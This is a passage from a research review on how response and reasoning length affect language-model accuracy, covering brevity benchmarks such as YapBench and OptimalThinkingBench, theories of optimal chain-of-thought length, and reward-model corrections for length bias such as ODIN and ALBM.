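| Test | About 2 billion parameters | About 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | +17.1 | −1.8 |
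| OCRBench (reading text in images) | +15.7 | +10.8 |
| CAPability (objects that a description mentions) | +13.1 | +6.7 |
| AI2D (diagrams) | +3.4 | −7.2 |
| 3DSRBench (spatial relations) | +1.4 | −10.5 |
| CountBench (counting) | −5.1 | −4.1 |
| DetailCaps (accuracy of a description's claims) | −10.2 | −3.2 |
| PixMo Points (pointing to objects) | −9.6 | −24.6 |

DatologyAI sorts the tests into eight groups and finds that long reasoning helped in four of them at the smaller size but only one at the larger. It concludes that larger models need long outputs less. But the larger Qwen3.5 model also wrote nearly eight times as much as the smaller one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of excessive length. Some of the differences also have little to do with length. PixMo Points requires coordinates in a fixed format, and DatologyAI suggests that the reasoning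 model found correct ones but abandoned them as it kept reasoning. When the study compared the 2-billion-parameter models at equal output lengths, Qwen3.5 was still about 7 points more accurate.

DatologyAI's other main claim is that wordiness without reasoning gains nothing, but its comparison reveals little about whether the extra words helped or hurt. Its control models, trained on uncurated data, wrote nearly 60 tokens per response and scored lower than the concise models on all 18 tests at both sizes. In the company's own analysis, the concise models were still 17.6 points more accurate when length was held equal, almost the same as the raw gap of 17.1. The better training data therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference.

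The results on image descriptions are more informative because the study measured completeness and accuracy separately. The long-winded Qwen3.5 models named more of the objects in an image, but the concise models' descriptions were more often accurate. The study counted a description as accurate if the reference captions supported at least 70% of the claims they could confirm or contradict. Whether shorter is better depends on the reader. A blind user exploring a photograph may want everything in it, while someone filing an insurance report may prefer fewer mistakes.

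Shorter text can also keep most of the information. DatologyAI's 2-billion-parameter model wrote descriptions averaging 993 characters, compared with 2,449 for its control. The short descriptions averaged 1.98 false statements, down from the control's 2.45, and 83.3% of their claims were supported, about the same as the control's 81.5%. These figures imply roughly 12 checkable claims in each short description and 13 in each long one. The improvement was mostly in what Grice called manner, since the short descriptions gave nearly the same amount of information in fewer words. Asking a model for a short answer might not shorten text in the same way, since Phare's instructions to be brief made false answers more common.

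This part of the study also shows how easily a quality measure can mislead. The larger Qwen3.5 model came last of 14 when DatologyAI scored descriptions by the share of their words that matched reference captions, but first when an AI judge checked individual claims. Word matching counted the model's introductory reasoning as unsupported content, so it penalized length itself. An experiment using such a measure would make brevity look beneficial almost regardless of what the short answers contained.

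### Greetings, simple facts and one-line commands

The case for penalizing length on easy requests depends on models writing too much when they answer them. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) measures this excess with YapBench, a benchmark of 304 prompts that need only a very short reply. Sixty are vague or empty messages such as "ok", "help" or a row of dots, 126 are factual questions, and 118 ask for a single command or line of code. The researchers wrote the shortest sufficient reply to each prompt and counted how many characters a model added beyond it. They tested 76 models without a system prompt, so the scores reflect the models' default behaviour.

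One question asks for the largest planet in the solar system, and "Jupiter" is a sufficient answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave only the name. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 added the planet's diameter and comparisons with other planets, which someone who wanted only the name did not need to read.

The amount of extra text varied by type of request, even among the ten most concise models. These are the median numbers of extra characters for seven of them:

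| Model | Vague messages | Factual questions | One-line code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 55.5 | 153.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30 | 42 | 155 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 196.5 | 45.5 | 27.5 |

A uniform length penalty suits this pattern badly, even within easy requests. GPT-5.2 could cut 190 characters from a typical reply to a vague message, but only about 21 from a reply to a one-line command. GPT-4.1 mini has the most excess length on commands, yet it is already concise with vague messages. The two GPT-5.2 rows also suggest that visible length may depend little on reasoning. YapBench excludes separately reported reasoning, and turning reasoning on hardly changed the length of the final answer.

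Newer models were slightly wordier, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21 across 57 models. An extra 190 characters is only about 30 words, or several seconds of reading. That adds up over millions of greetings, but a user would probably accept it to avoid one confident false answer.

YapBench measures how much text could be cut from a reply, but not whether cutting it would help. Borisov and colleagues didn't check whether answers were correct, because they reasoned that almost any current model can handle such easy prompts, and they didn't ask people which replies they preferred. Their standard always counts a sentence explaining a shell command as surplus, although a beginner might have asked for the explanation next. They plan to add tasks where detail is useful. Without those, GPT-3.5 Turbo's first place could mean that it adjusts well to easy requests or that it writes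 too little on everything.

Two earlier findings they summarize bear more directly on accuracy. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that models often used more words than necessary even when asked to be concise, and that their wordy answers tended to be less accurate. Wordy answers also tended to show signs of uncertainty, so uncertainty may cause the extra length, in which case a shorter reply would be just as wrong. Chiang and Lee (2024) found that when the answer to a question already appeared in the text, models often performed unnecessary calculations, which sometimes introduced errors. This better supports brevity on trivial questions, though it comes from older models and concerns unnecessary calculation more than polite padding.

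### Evidence by type of task

None of these experiments asked a model to write a program longer than one line, explain a concept or summarize a document. The closest case for programming is Anthropic's word limit in Claude Code, which was a change to a live product. The results so far also don't show that brevity consistently helps on easy tasks and hurts on hard ones. The best-supported harm is on short factual questions that rest on a false premise, even though a brief answer to them seems natural.

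| Task | Effect of brevity | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Questions based on false or satirical content | 11 of 17 models repeated more falsehoods, with scores down by up to 20% | Moderate: Le Jeune and colleagues changed only the instruction, but on older models without hidden reasoning |
| Ordinary factual questions | Models add text by default; effect of removing it on accuracy not measured | Good for the surplus, none for the effect |
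| Greetings and vague messages | Same | Good for the surplus, none for the effect |
| One-line commands and code | Same, with large differences between models | Good for the surplus, none for the effect |
| School mathematics | Large models improved on selected problems | Weak: 13 problems on which Hakim had found large models doing worse than small ones |
| Multiple-choice science and common sense | Large models improved on selected problems | Weak: same selection, and the answer format changed too |
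| Questions about a passage | Unclear | None: both prompts asked for short answers |
| Describing images | Fewer false statements at nearly the same information; long-winded models named more objects | Weak to moderate: different training, not different instructions |
| Longer programs and debugging | Not measured | None from these experiments |
| Explanation and analysis | Not measured | None from these experiments |
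| Summarizing documents | Not measured | None from these experiments |

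## Reasoning-length experiments: how the best length moves with difficulty and model

The prompt experiments left out explanation, analysis and longer programs, partly because the quality of such answers is hard to score. Reasoning problems are easier to score because a program can check the answer to a sum or the output of a short piece of code. Researchers can therefore collect thousands of responses and plot accuracy against the number of tokens, without relying on a judge who may prefer long text. These plots show reasoning length, which for older models includes the working in the visible answer.

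### Why long reasoning is often wrong

A model usually chooses its own reasoning length and writes more on hard problems, so long responses would contain more errors even if length did no harm. One way to control for difficulty is to compare several responses to the same question. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) does this for chains of thought, the step-by-step working that precedes an answer. The shortest chain for each question was 25% to 50% shorter than a random one, and choosing it raised average accuracy on mathematics by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points. The longest chain had up to 75% more tokens than a random one, and choosing it lowered accuracy by 5.4 to 18.8 points. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) likewise reports that incorrect responses were significantly longer than correct ones.

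This comparison keeps the question constant, but it doesn't show that extra tokens cause errors. A model that makes a mistake early may write more because it is trying to recover, and in that case stopping it sooner wouldn't make its answer correct.

Changing the reasoning length through the prompt is a better test of whether length affects accuracy. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) compares many prompts and finds that each question has a sharp token threshold. The model succeeds if its chain of thought is longer than the threshold and fails if it is shorter. Accuracy depends mainly on the length of the reasoning, and much less on which instruction shortened it. The threshold corresponds to the minimum length L in PACE's bound.

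The two kinds of result are compatible. Answers shorter than the threshold are wrong, but length beyond it is mostly unnecessary or a sign that the model is struggling, and a penalty can remove some of that excess with little loss of accuracy. A uniform penalty is therefore safe only if it keeps the answer to every question above that question's threshold, so it matters how much the thresholds differ.

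### Critical length

Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, measured how the best length varies by giving 15 models ten kinds of puzzle, such as following a pointer through a list, checking whether brackets balance, and predicting the result of a short Python function. They gave no instructions about length, grouped the responses by length, and looked for the length at which accuracy was highest, which they call the critical length. Across tasks and models, accuracy was lower for responses shorter or longer than this.

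To find out what moves the peak, they described each puzzle as a deterministic finite automaton, an imaginary machine that is always in one of a fixed set of states and may change state each time it reads a symbol. To tell whether 00110 contains an even number of ones, the machine needs two states, "even" and "odd", and makes five moves, one per digit. The number of moves is the run length, N, and the number of states is k. A longer string increases N, while asking for the remainder when the number of ones is divided by three instead of two increases k.

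Critical length rose with N, the number of steps. The correlation averaged 0.80 across 11 models and ranged from 0.60 to 0.96. The average correlation with k, the number of possibilities at each step, was only 0.23. Lee, Rush and Vafa conclude that reasoning tokens mainly help a model keep track of its place in a sequence of steps. A problem with many steps therefore needs more text than one with many possibilities at each step. But the correlation with k varied widely between models. It was −0.88 for one small model and 0.84 for another.

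Each range in this table runs from the smallest to the largest critical length, in tokens, as the researchers varied N and k:

| Model | Following a pointer | Boolean expressions | Shuffled objects | Logical deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83–653 | 26–2,359 | 102–260 | 213–491 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76–482 | 75–1,081 | 120–540 | 195–324 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99–549 | 43–841 | 164–355 | 338–2,315 |
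| DeepSeek-R1 | 258–1,683 | 134–4,145 | 415–1,325 | 535–957 |
| o3-mini | 49–1,273 | 49–4,230 | 145–1,248 | 370–4,573 |

Critical length varies widely within tasks as well as between them. For o3-mini, it varied by a factor of 86 across problems that all asked whether a Boolean expression was true or false. If a developer set one length penalty for logic puzzles and another for arithmetic, each penalty would still be uniform within its class and would fit many of the problems badly.

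The table also suggests that better models do not always need less reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are the same size, but R1 was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. R1 was slightly more accurate on the puzzles that both could do, but its smallest critical lengths in the table are 1.6 to 3.1 times V3's. A length penalty that suits V3 could therefore be too strong for R1.

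The models set their own response lengths in the experiments that produced these peaks. Where possible, the researchers also made each model always pick its most likely next token, so it gave only one response per puzzle. Long and short responses therefore came mostly from different puzzles, and the puzzles with long responses may have been harder even when N and k were the same. Lee, Rush and Vafa acknowledge that their framework doesn't explain the drop beyond the peak, since an automaton could loop through correct states forever. In one of their error examples, DeepSeek-R1 recounts a string of brackets many times while checking it and gets 18, 19 and 20. The recounting may have caused the mistake, or the model may have kept recounting because its reasoning had already gone wrong.

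A linear formula based on N and k predicted the critical length for new puzzles, and keeping only responses near that length raised accuracy by 0 to 3.8 points, about 2 on average. This is a modest gain for a method that requires knowing the puzzle's structure beforehand.

### Where training settles

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *When More is Less* that accuracy first rises and then falls as the number of reasoning steps increases. The best number of steps is higher for harder tasks and lower for more capable models. Several theories now try to explain this pattern. During reinforcement learning, models also moved towards shorter chains of reasoning as their accuracy improved.

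Gan, Hao and Liu (2026), in *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?*, studied the reasoning lengths that models settle on in training when the reward depends on the answer and not on length. They trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on GSM8K and on each of the five levels of MATH, the set of competition problems that MATH500 is drawn from. The model settled on longer reasoning at each step from GSM8K through MATH levels 1 to 5, and so did three smaller Qwen2.5 models. Among 11 models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, larger models settled on shorter reasoning than smaller ones in the same family. Five training algorithms led to similar lengths, which suggests that length depends more on the task and the model than on the algorithm.

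Gan and colleagues call the length at which responses settled during training optimal, but accuracy may not peak there. The runs lasted at most 50 training steps, and the Qwen2.5 and Llama models were limited to 2,048 tokens per response, which could have shortened responses to the hardest problems. The order of the difficulty levels by length is therefore more informative than the exact length for any one level.

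Their explanation treats reasoning as a walk downhill, where height represents the distance from a correct solution:

1. Each reasoning step moves the model towards a solution, with some random noise.
2. The amount of noise is inversely proportional to the number of steps, L. A few large steps are rough, and many small ones are precise.
3. With too few steps, noise throws the walk off course. This part of the error is roughly proportional to 1/L, and they compare it to underfitting, the failure of a model too simple for its data.
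4. With too many steps, there is too little noise to hide accidental details of the question, and the reasoning starts to follow them. This part grows roughly as √(L log L), and they compare it to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data.
5. The sum of the two parts is smallest at a length in between.

Without the logarithm, the error formula becomes A/L + B√L, which is lowest at L = (2A/B)^(2/3). Doubling A, which grows with task difficulty, makes the best length 59% longer. Doubling B, which Gan and colleagues associate with more capable models, makes it 37% shorter.

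The link between B and capability is the weakest part. It rests on the assumption that stronger models' reasoning varies more from one question to another, which increases the risk of overfitting. A simpler explanation for the shorter chains is that a strong model can do more in each step. The formula in the main argument is also only an upper bound on the error, so the length that minimizes it may not minimize the error itself.

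Gan and colleagues' alternative derivation has a more basic problem, because it assumes that a model can't absorb more information from its training data than one chain of thought can hold. But a trained model can answer thousands of different questions, so it must hold far more information than it writes in any one answer. They do say that they use the classical bounds as a conceptual proxy, because reinforcement learning breaks the assumption of independent training data. Their experiments support the link between difficulty and length better than the link to overfitting.

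### An optimum from splitting a choice

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, reach an optimum without overfitting. They treat answering a question as choosing one of N possible answers. If a model has to choose among m options, they argue, its error grows in proportion to m^(2/d), where d is the number of independent dimensions in the model's internal representation of the text. Reasoning replaces one large choice with n smaller ones. If each step offers the same number of options, that number is N^(1/n), and the total error is proportional to

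n × N^(2/(dn))

Suppose there are 1,000 possible answers and d is 2. In relative units, choosing directly gives an error of 1,000. Three steps with ten options each reduce it to 30, and seven steps reduce it to about 19. With 20 steps the error rises to 28, because the choices were already easy and each extra step is another chance to go wrong. If there are only three possible answers, a direct choice gives an error of 3 and three steps give 4.3, so reasoning increases the error.

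The best number of steps is (2/d) × ln N, or 6.9 in the larger example. Squaring N, the number of possible answers, doubles the best number of steps. Nadgir and colleagues expect d to be higher in more capable models, whose representations capture more of the task. Raising d from 2 to 3 lowers the best number of steps from 6.9 to 4.6. The theory therefore predicts both trends that Wu and colleagues found, but this is a weak test because they had already published those trends.

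Nadgir and colleagues also tested the prediction on real problems, using prompts to vary how long models reasoned. This makes their evidence less vulnerable to the lost-driver problem, although a prompt can change more than length. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the lowest error at intermediate lengths on GSM8K and MATH500. They tested DeepSeek-V3 on AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, sorted into four groups by the model's average reasoning length. The group with the longest reasoning, about a sixth of the problems, had no clear optimum, though more reasoning could still lower accuracy there.

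The unclear optimum on the hardest problems is a serious gap, because a uniform penalty is supposed to do the most harm there. The researchers also chose the boundaries between the groups to get the clearest signal, which makes the peaks in the other three groups less convincing. They say that their experiments on real data don't definitively prove that an optimal length exists. There is better evidence for a minimum length that a problem requires than for an optimal length, and the case against a uniform penalty depends only on the minimum.

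### Too much on easy questions, too little on hard ones

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, tests for both errors by combining 1,460 easy questions with 610 hard ones. The easy set contains simple mathematics and questions such as how many centimetres there are in a one-metre rod. The hard set contains logic, graph and geometry puzzles and recent competition mathematics.

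The easy and hard sets differ by design. A model without a reasoning phase answered most of the easy questions correctly in all eight attempts. The hard set includes only kinds of task on which a small reasoning model beat a much larger model without reasoning by more than ten points. The benchmark can therefore show whether a model adjusts its reasoning, but not how many everyday requests resemble either set.

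On the easy questions, the score penalizes length. A correct answer that uses T reasoning tokens scores 1 − T/1,000, or zero if T is 1,000 or more. On the hard questions, only accuracy counts. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two results, which is low if either is low. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the 33 models, with 71.1 out of 100, followed by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with 68.3. Newer models have since replaced these, but comparisons within a single model are still informative.

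Some models let the user turn reasoning on or off, so the same model can be compared with and without it. With reasoning on, Qwen3-235B's accuracy on hard questions rose from 18.9% to 55.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 32.1% to 58.3%. On easy questions, Qwen3 used an average of 1,632 reasoning tokens and went from 96.9% to 98.3%, while Claude used 706 and went from 97.4% to 99.3%. Accuracy on easy questions rose by 1.4 to 4.8 points in all four such models in Aggarwal and colleagues' main results, although they describe the extra reasoning as bringing no improvement. They do show individual cases in which a model found the right answer and then changed it to a wrong one after more reasoning. Overall, though, excess reasoning wasted time and computing but did not reduce accuracy.

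Aggarwal and colleagues then tested five published methods for shortening reasoning, one of them on two models. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points:

| Model and method | Tokens, easy | Accuracy, easy | Tokens, hard | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with VeriThinker | −41% | +0.4 | −49% | −4.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with SB-DS | −91% | −9.3 | −73% | −9.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with L1 | −12% | −0.4 | −76% | −1.8 |
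| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with AdaptThink | −82% | −0.7 | −13% | +1.8 |
| Qwen3-8B with model merging | −36% | −0.5 | −15% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B with L1 | −45% | −0.6 | −65% | −13.1 |

Methods that reduce excess reasoning lowered accuracy on the hard questions in five of the six cases. The losses depended on where a method cut reasoning, and the three largest came from methods that removed about half or more of it on hard questions. AdaptThink, which adds a length term to the training reward, removed most of the reasoning on easy questions and little on hard ones, and it lost no accuracy on the hard set. On the 7-billion-parameter model, L1 removed only 12% of the tokens on easy questions, where the excess was, and 76% on hard ones.

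Half of the hard score comes from 60 competition problems, so changes of one or two points may be due to chance, and AdaptThink's 1.8-point gain is better read as no clear loss. Its savings on easy questions shrank from 82% to 37% outside mathematics, which suggests that what it learned about when to be brief was partly specific to that subject.

Asking the Qwen3 models not to overthink shortened their reasoning more on easy questions than on hard ones. On easy questions, reasoning fell by 23% and accuracy stayed at 96.7%. On hard questions, reasoning fell by only 6%, and accuracy dropped from 43.1% to 42.0%. This suggests that a uniform instruction need not shorten reasoning equally on every task, though it may still slightly reduce accuracy on hard questions.

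Models don't always match the amount of reasoning to what a question needs. They used more tokens on questions with numerical answers, even when the answer was a simple fact. Each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question lengthened the reasoning by about 42 tokens. Sorting questions into simple and complex with a separate program only partly solved this. The Qwen3 models still averaged 876 reasoning tokens on easy questions, and their accuracy on hard ones fell from 45.9% to 41.7% because the program sent some of them to the mode without reasoning.

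### From reasoning to visible answers

The thresholds apply directly to a model that does its working in the visible answer. If a problem needs 200 tokens of working, a 100-token limit on the answer makes that model fail, but it may not hurt a model with hidden reasoning.

When the reasoning is hidden, the best length for the visible answer depends on things these experiments didn't measure. They gave full marks for a correct result, whether or not a reader could follow it. Hidden reasoning uses computing time and makes the reader wait, while visible text takes up the reader's attention and may also be what the reader asked for. In the value-and-price model, reasoning and answers would each have their own t, the amount of text the task needs, and c, the cost per token.

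A question's difficulty for a model is also a poor guide to how much detail the user needs. A Boolean expression may take o3-mini more than 4,000 tokens of reasoning and still have a one-word answer. Almost any model can easily describe how to change a tyre, but someone doing it for the first time needs every step, including loosening the nuts before lifting the car. A length penalty relaxed only on problems that are hard for the model would make these instructions too short.

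The effect of model capability on reasoning length doesn't carry over to visible answers either. A stronger model may need fewer reasoning steps to reach a conclusion, but a beginner needs as much explanation as before to understand it. If developers shortened answers along with reasoning as models improved, the answers would eventually become too short for beginners.

There isn't yet a length curve that can be applied to open-ended work. Nadgir and colleagues limit their theory to tasks with a small set of valid answers, such as mathematics, logic and code, and say it may not fully capture creative writing. Explanations and summaries pose a similar problem because many different versions can be good.

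## Reward-model experiments: what is lost when length is removed from the score

Researchers have to rely on reward models to score explanations and other open-ended answers, which makes another kind of experiment possible. They can remove the effect of length from the score, then check how often the corrected model still agrees with the raters. Agreement should hold up if length contributed only bias, but fall if longer answers were often better, especially on the requests where length mattered most.

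The usual measure is accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the raters preferred. A drop in accuracy is hard to interpret because raters have a length bias too. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, point out that ranking answers by length alone would correctly predict every comparison in which raters preferred the longer answer. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore have come from a shortcut that the model should not use.

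### Balancing the training pairs

Singhal and colleagues made an early correction for length by changing the data. They grouped comparisons by how much longer or shorter the preferred answer was than the rejected one, in steps of 10 tokens. For example, if preferred answers were 20 tokens longer more often than they were 20 tokens shorter, the researchers discarded comparisons from the larger group until the two groups were equal. After that, length no longer predicted which answer was preferred.

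Another method, random pairing, adds comparisons instead of removing them. For a given request, each new comparison ranks the rejected answer above a good answer to a different request, so the reward model has to learn to judge whether an answer is relevant.

| Reward model | WebGPT (open questions) | Stack (technical) | RLCD (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, uncorrected | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
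| Accuracy, balanced | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Accuracy, random pairing | 62.5% | 72.6% | 80% |
| Correlation with length, uncorrected | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation with length, balanced | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Correlation with length, random pairing | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

Balancing the data by length lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points on every dataset and left the WebGPT model barely better than chance. Removing length can't explain the whole loss, because accuracy on RLCD fell by 7 points although the correlation with length hardly changed. Balancing also shrinks the training set, since offsetting the raters' preference for longer answers means discarding at least 11% of the WebGPT comparisons and 26% of the RLCD ones. Random pairing removed between a third and a half of the correlation without lowering accuracy, so at least that much of the length effect was not needed for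 accuracy.

Of Singhal and colleagues' results, the hardest to reconcile with the view that technical answers need length came from an assistant trained on the balanced Stack scores. Its answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 257 after ordinary training and 203 before any, and it won 57% of comparisons against the ordinarily trained assistant. A reward model that agreed less with the raters had produced an assistant with better and much shorter answers. One possible explanation is that the Stack answers were already close to the experiment's length limit before training, so many of the 257-token answers may have been incomplete and lost easily to complete answers of 148 tokens. On RLCD, the assistant trained on balanced data won only 44% of comparisons.

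### Two scores, one discarded

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, change the reward model instead of the data. An ordinary reward model ends in a single layer that turns its internal representation of a request and an answer into one score. ODIN has two such outputs, or heads, one for quality (Q) and one for length (L). Training combines three aims:

1. The sum Q + L should predict which answer the raters preferred, under the same Bradley-Terry model as before.
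2. L should correlate with the number of tokens as strongly as possible, and Q as weakly as possible. The loss for this is |corr(Q, n)| − corr(L, n), where n is the number of tokens, and its lowest possible value is −1.
3. The two heads should read different directions in the internal representation, so training also penalizes any overlap between their weights.

The developer then discards L and trains the assistant on Q alone. The length head is meant to capture whatever part of the raters' preferences length can explain, so that the quality head doesn't.

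On OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked, removing length from the score lowered accuracy only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.2%, while the correlation between score and length fell to about −0.03. Accuracy dropped from 86.8% to 82.4% when raters had preferred the longer answer, and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% when they had preferred the shorter one.

Those last figures show that length can still matter when its correlation with reward is near zero. Raters preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test comparisons, while ODIN's accuracies imply that it chose the longer answer in about 73%, down from 78% for the uncorrected model. The correlation pools answers to different requests, whereas accuracy compares two answers to the same request. A reward model can therefore favour the longer answer to nearly every request and still show no overall correlation, if it gives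 lower scores to all answers to the requests that attract long ones.

Chen and colleagues then trained 7-billion-parameter assistants with many settings and used GPT-4 to compare them at matching lengths. Subtracting a fixed amount per token from an ordinary reward improved the trade-off between length and win rate, but ODIN improved it more. Eight college students also preferred the ODIN assistants' answers at three average lengths, although their guidelines favored brevity. Scores on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning barely differed between the methods.

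Two later papers also found fixed length penalties inferior. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that two versions of a causal correction applied during reward-model training both outperformed an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), a penalty applied to the scores that labelled new training pairs shortened answers only slightly and made the assistant worse. These comparisons favour correcting the reward model over penalizing its output, but none separates easy requests from demanding ones, so they don't show which requests get worse answers under either method.

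### Letting the request set the weight

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that balancing and ODIN lose accuracy because they treat length the same way for every request. Their method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), keeps ODIN's two heads and adds a third that reads only the request. The score becomes

R(x, y) = q(x, y) + p(x) · l(x, y)

Here x is the request, y the answer, q the quality score, l the length score and p(x) the weight that length receives for that request. Setting p to 0 for every request gives ODIN's quality-only score, and any other constant gives a uniform correction. ALBM learns p from the same comparisons as the rest of the model and takes 0.75% more computing time per score.

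In an invented example, a short answer has a quality score of 1.0 and a length score of 0.2, and a long one has 0.8 and 1.0. If p, the weight on length, is 0.1, the short answer totals 1.02 and the long one 0.90. Raising p to 0.5 puts the long answer ahead, 1.30 to 1.10. The ranking changes at p = 0.25, so a reward model can rank a short answer higher on one request and a long answer higher on another without changing how it scores quality or length.

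Bu and colleagues, who work at the Chinese financial technology company Du Xiaoman, trained all four kinds of reward model on WebGPT, starting from Vicuna-7B, a 2023 chat model. The last two columns give the share of comparisons in which the model chose the wrong answer:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors when raters preferred the shorter answer | Errors on all other pairs |
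|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.622 | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Balanced | 0.591 | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 0.579 | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| ALBM | 0.632 | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% |

The paper calls a pair "length-neutral" if the preferred answer was the shorter one and "length-sensitive" otherwise. The last column covers the length-sensitive pairs. The paper describes the two classes as kinds of query, with "Explain to me like I'm five" as an example of a request that calls for length and a question about what makes garlic spicy as an example of one that doesn't. But the same question could fall in either class, depending on which two answers the raters saw.

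This makes the error rates partly circular. A model that always chose the longer answer would make no errors on length-sensitive pairs of unequal length and would get every length-neutral pair wrong. Any correction that weakens a preference for length will therefore tend to raise errors on length-sensitive pairs and lower them on length-neutral pairs, even if all requests need the same treatment. The error rate on length-sensitive pairs rose from 19.5% to about 45%, while errors on length-neutral pairs fell by about two-fifths. Lamparth and colleagues later cited the result as a failure rate that more than doubled on length-sensitive prompts, which omits the decrease and mislabels pairs of answers as prompts.

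A fairer comparison gives both classes equal weight, so that a general preference for long answers doesn't raise accuracy. The average accuracy is then 58.2% for the uncorrected model, 59.2% for the balanced one, 57.9% for ODIN and 61.5% for ALBM. By this measure, the two uniform corrections caused almost no loss in the model's ability to distinguish good answers from bad. Most of the drop in overall accuracy came from removing length as a cue, which had helped because raters chose the longer answer more often than not.

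Raters preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of WebGPT comparisons. The error rates imply that the uncorrected model chose the longer answer about 73% of the time, ALBM about 59%, and the balanced and ODIN models just under half. The two uniform corrections, balanced and ODIN, therefore chose longer answers less often than the raters did, whereas on OpenAssistant ODIN chose them more often than the raters did. The same method can leave too much weight on length in one dataset and too little in another. Whether the WebGPT result is an overcorrection depends on how much of the raters' preference for length was justified.

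ALBM still leads after the reweighting, which is the best evidence that taking the request into account helps. But p(x) can only learn how strongly length predicts the raters' choices for a given kind of request. If long answers impress raters more when the subject is medicine than when it is cooking, ALBM will learn to reward padding in medical answers, and its accuracy will rise because the test uses the same raters' judgments.

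One further experiment, by Bu and colleagues, does sort requests by type, using questions from four Reddit forums on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. They measured each reward model's accuracy after lengthening the preferred answers and shortening the rejected ones, then again after doing the opposite. The gap between the two accuracies shows how much a model relies on length. The correlation between people's ratings and answer length varied considerably between forums. ALBM's reliance on length followed that variation more closely than ODIN's, which stayed low, or the uncorrected model's, which stayed high. This is the right kind of test, but it covers only four forums, and the measure does not distinguish a preference for long answers from a preference for short ones.

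### Chat answers and technical answers

Bu and colleagues also tested the WebGPT-trained models on two other datasets, and trained new ones from two other base models:

| Test | Uncorrected | Balanced | ODIN | ALBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (RM-static) | 0.634 | 0.633 | 0.631 | 0.651 |
| Technical questions (StackExchange) | 0.607 | 0.542 | 0.544 | 0.591 |
| Base model Vicuna-13B | 0.633 | 0.576 | 0.587 | 0.629 |
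| Base model Llama 3 8B | 0.645 | 0.610 | 0.602 | 0.633 |

The first two rows help show whether one correction suits every task. The same reward models, with the same correction, lost almost nothing on conversations but more than six points on technical questions. The size of the correction doesn't explain the difference, because ODIN lowered the correlation with length by 0.42 on the chat data and by only 0.26 on the technical data. Apparently, either length better predicted which answer people preferred on technical questions, or the corrected models had less other information to use there.

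That second possibility matters because the models had seen no technical comparisons in training. An accuracy of 0.607 is already low, and a model that knows little about programming may use length as a stand-in for thoroughness. Singhal and colleagues trained on each dataset separately, and balancing lowered accuracy by 8.9 points on WebGPT, 8.1 on Stack and 6.9 on RLCD, so the drop on technical answers was not unusual. The six-point gap may therefore reflect how a correction behaves on unfamiliar subjects more than how much length technical answers need. StackExchange votes are also only a rough guide to quality, since they depend partly on when an answer appeared and how many people saw it.

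ALBM reduced the technical loss to 1.7 points. With the other two base models, it also scored below the uncorrected model, by 0.3 points with Vicuna-13B and 1.2 with Llama 3. It beat the uniform corrections in all five settings and the uncorrected model in two. Without error bars, a one-point lead on WebGPT is weak evidence of improvement. If the test had 2,000 comparisons, chance alone would give each accuracy a standard error of about 1.1 points.

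Bu and colleagues acknowledge that some combinations of model and dataset showed no length exploitation in preliminary experiments. Their results concern cases where it did occur, in models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 13 billion parameters.

### What the trained assistants wrote

Accuracy matters only if it changes the assistant. Bu and colleagues therefore trained one assistant on each reward model, and GPT-4o compared its answers with those of the assistant trained on uncorrected scores, which averaged 261 tokens. Each cell in the last three columns gives wins, ties and losses in percent:

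| Assistant | Average tokens | All requests | Length-sensitive | Length-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 198 | 16 / 34 / 50 | 12 / 36 / 52 | 20 / 32 / 48 |
| Balanced | 125 | 25 / 30 / 45 | 20 / 24 / 56 | 30 / 36 / 34 |
| ODIN | 206 | 28 / 41 / 31 | 26 / 34 / 40 | 30 / 48 / 22 |
| ALBM | 228 | 37 / 35 / 28 | 40 / 30 / 30 | 34 / 40 / 26 |

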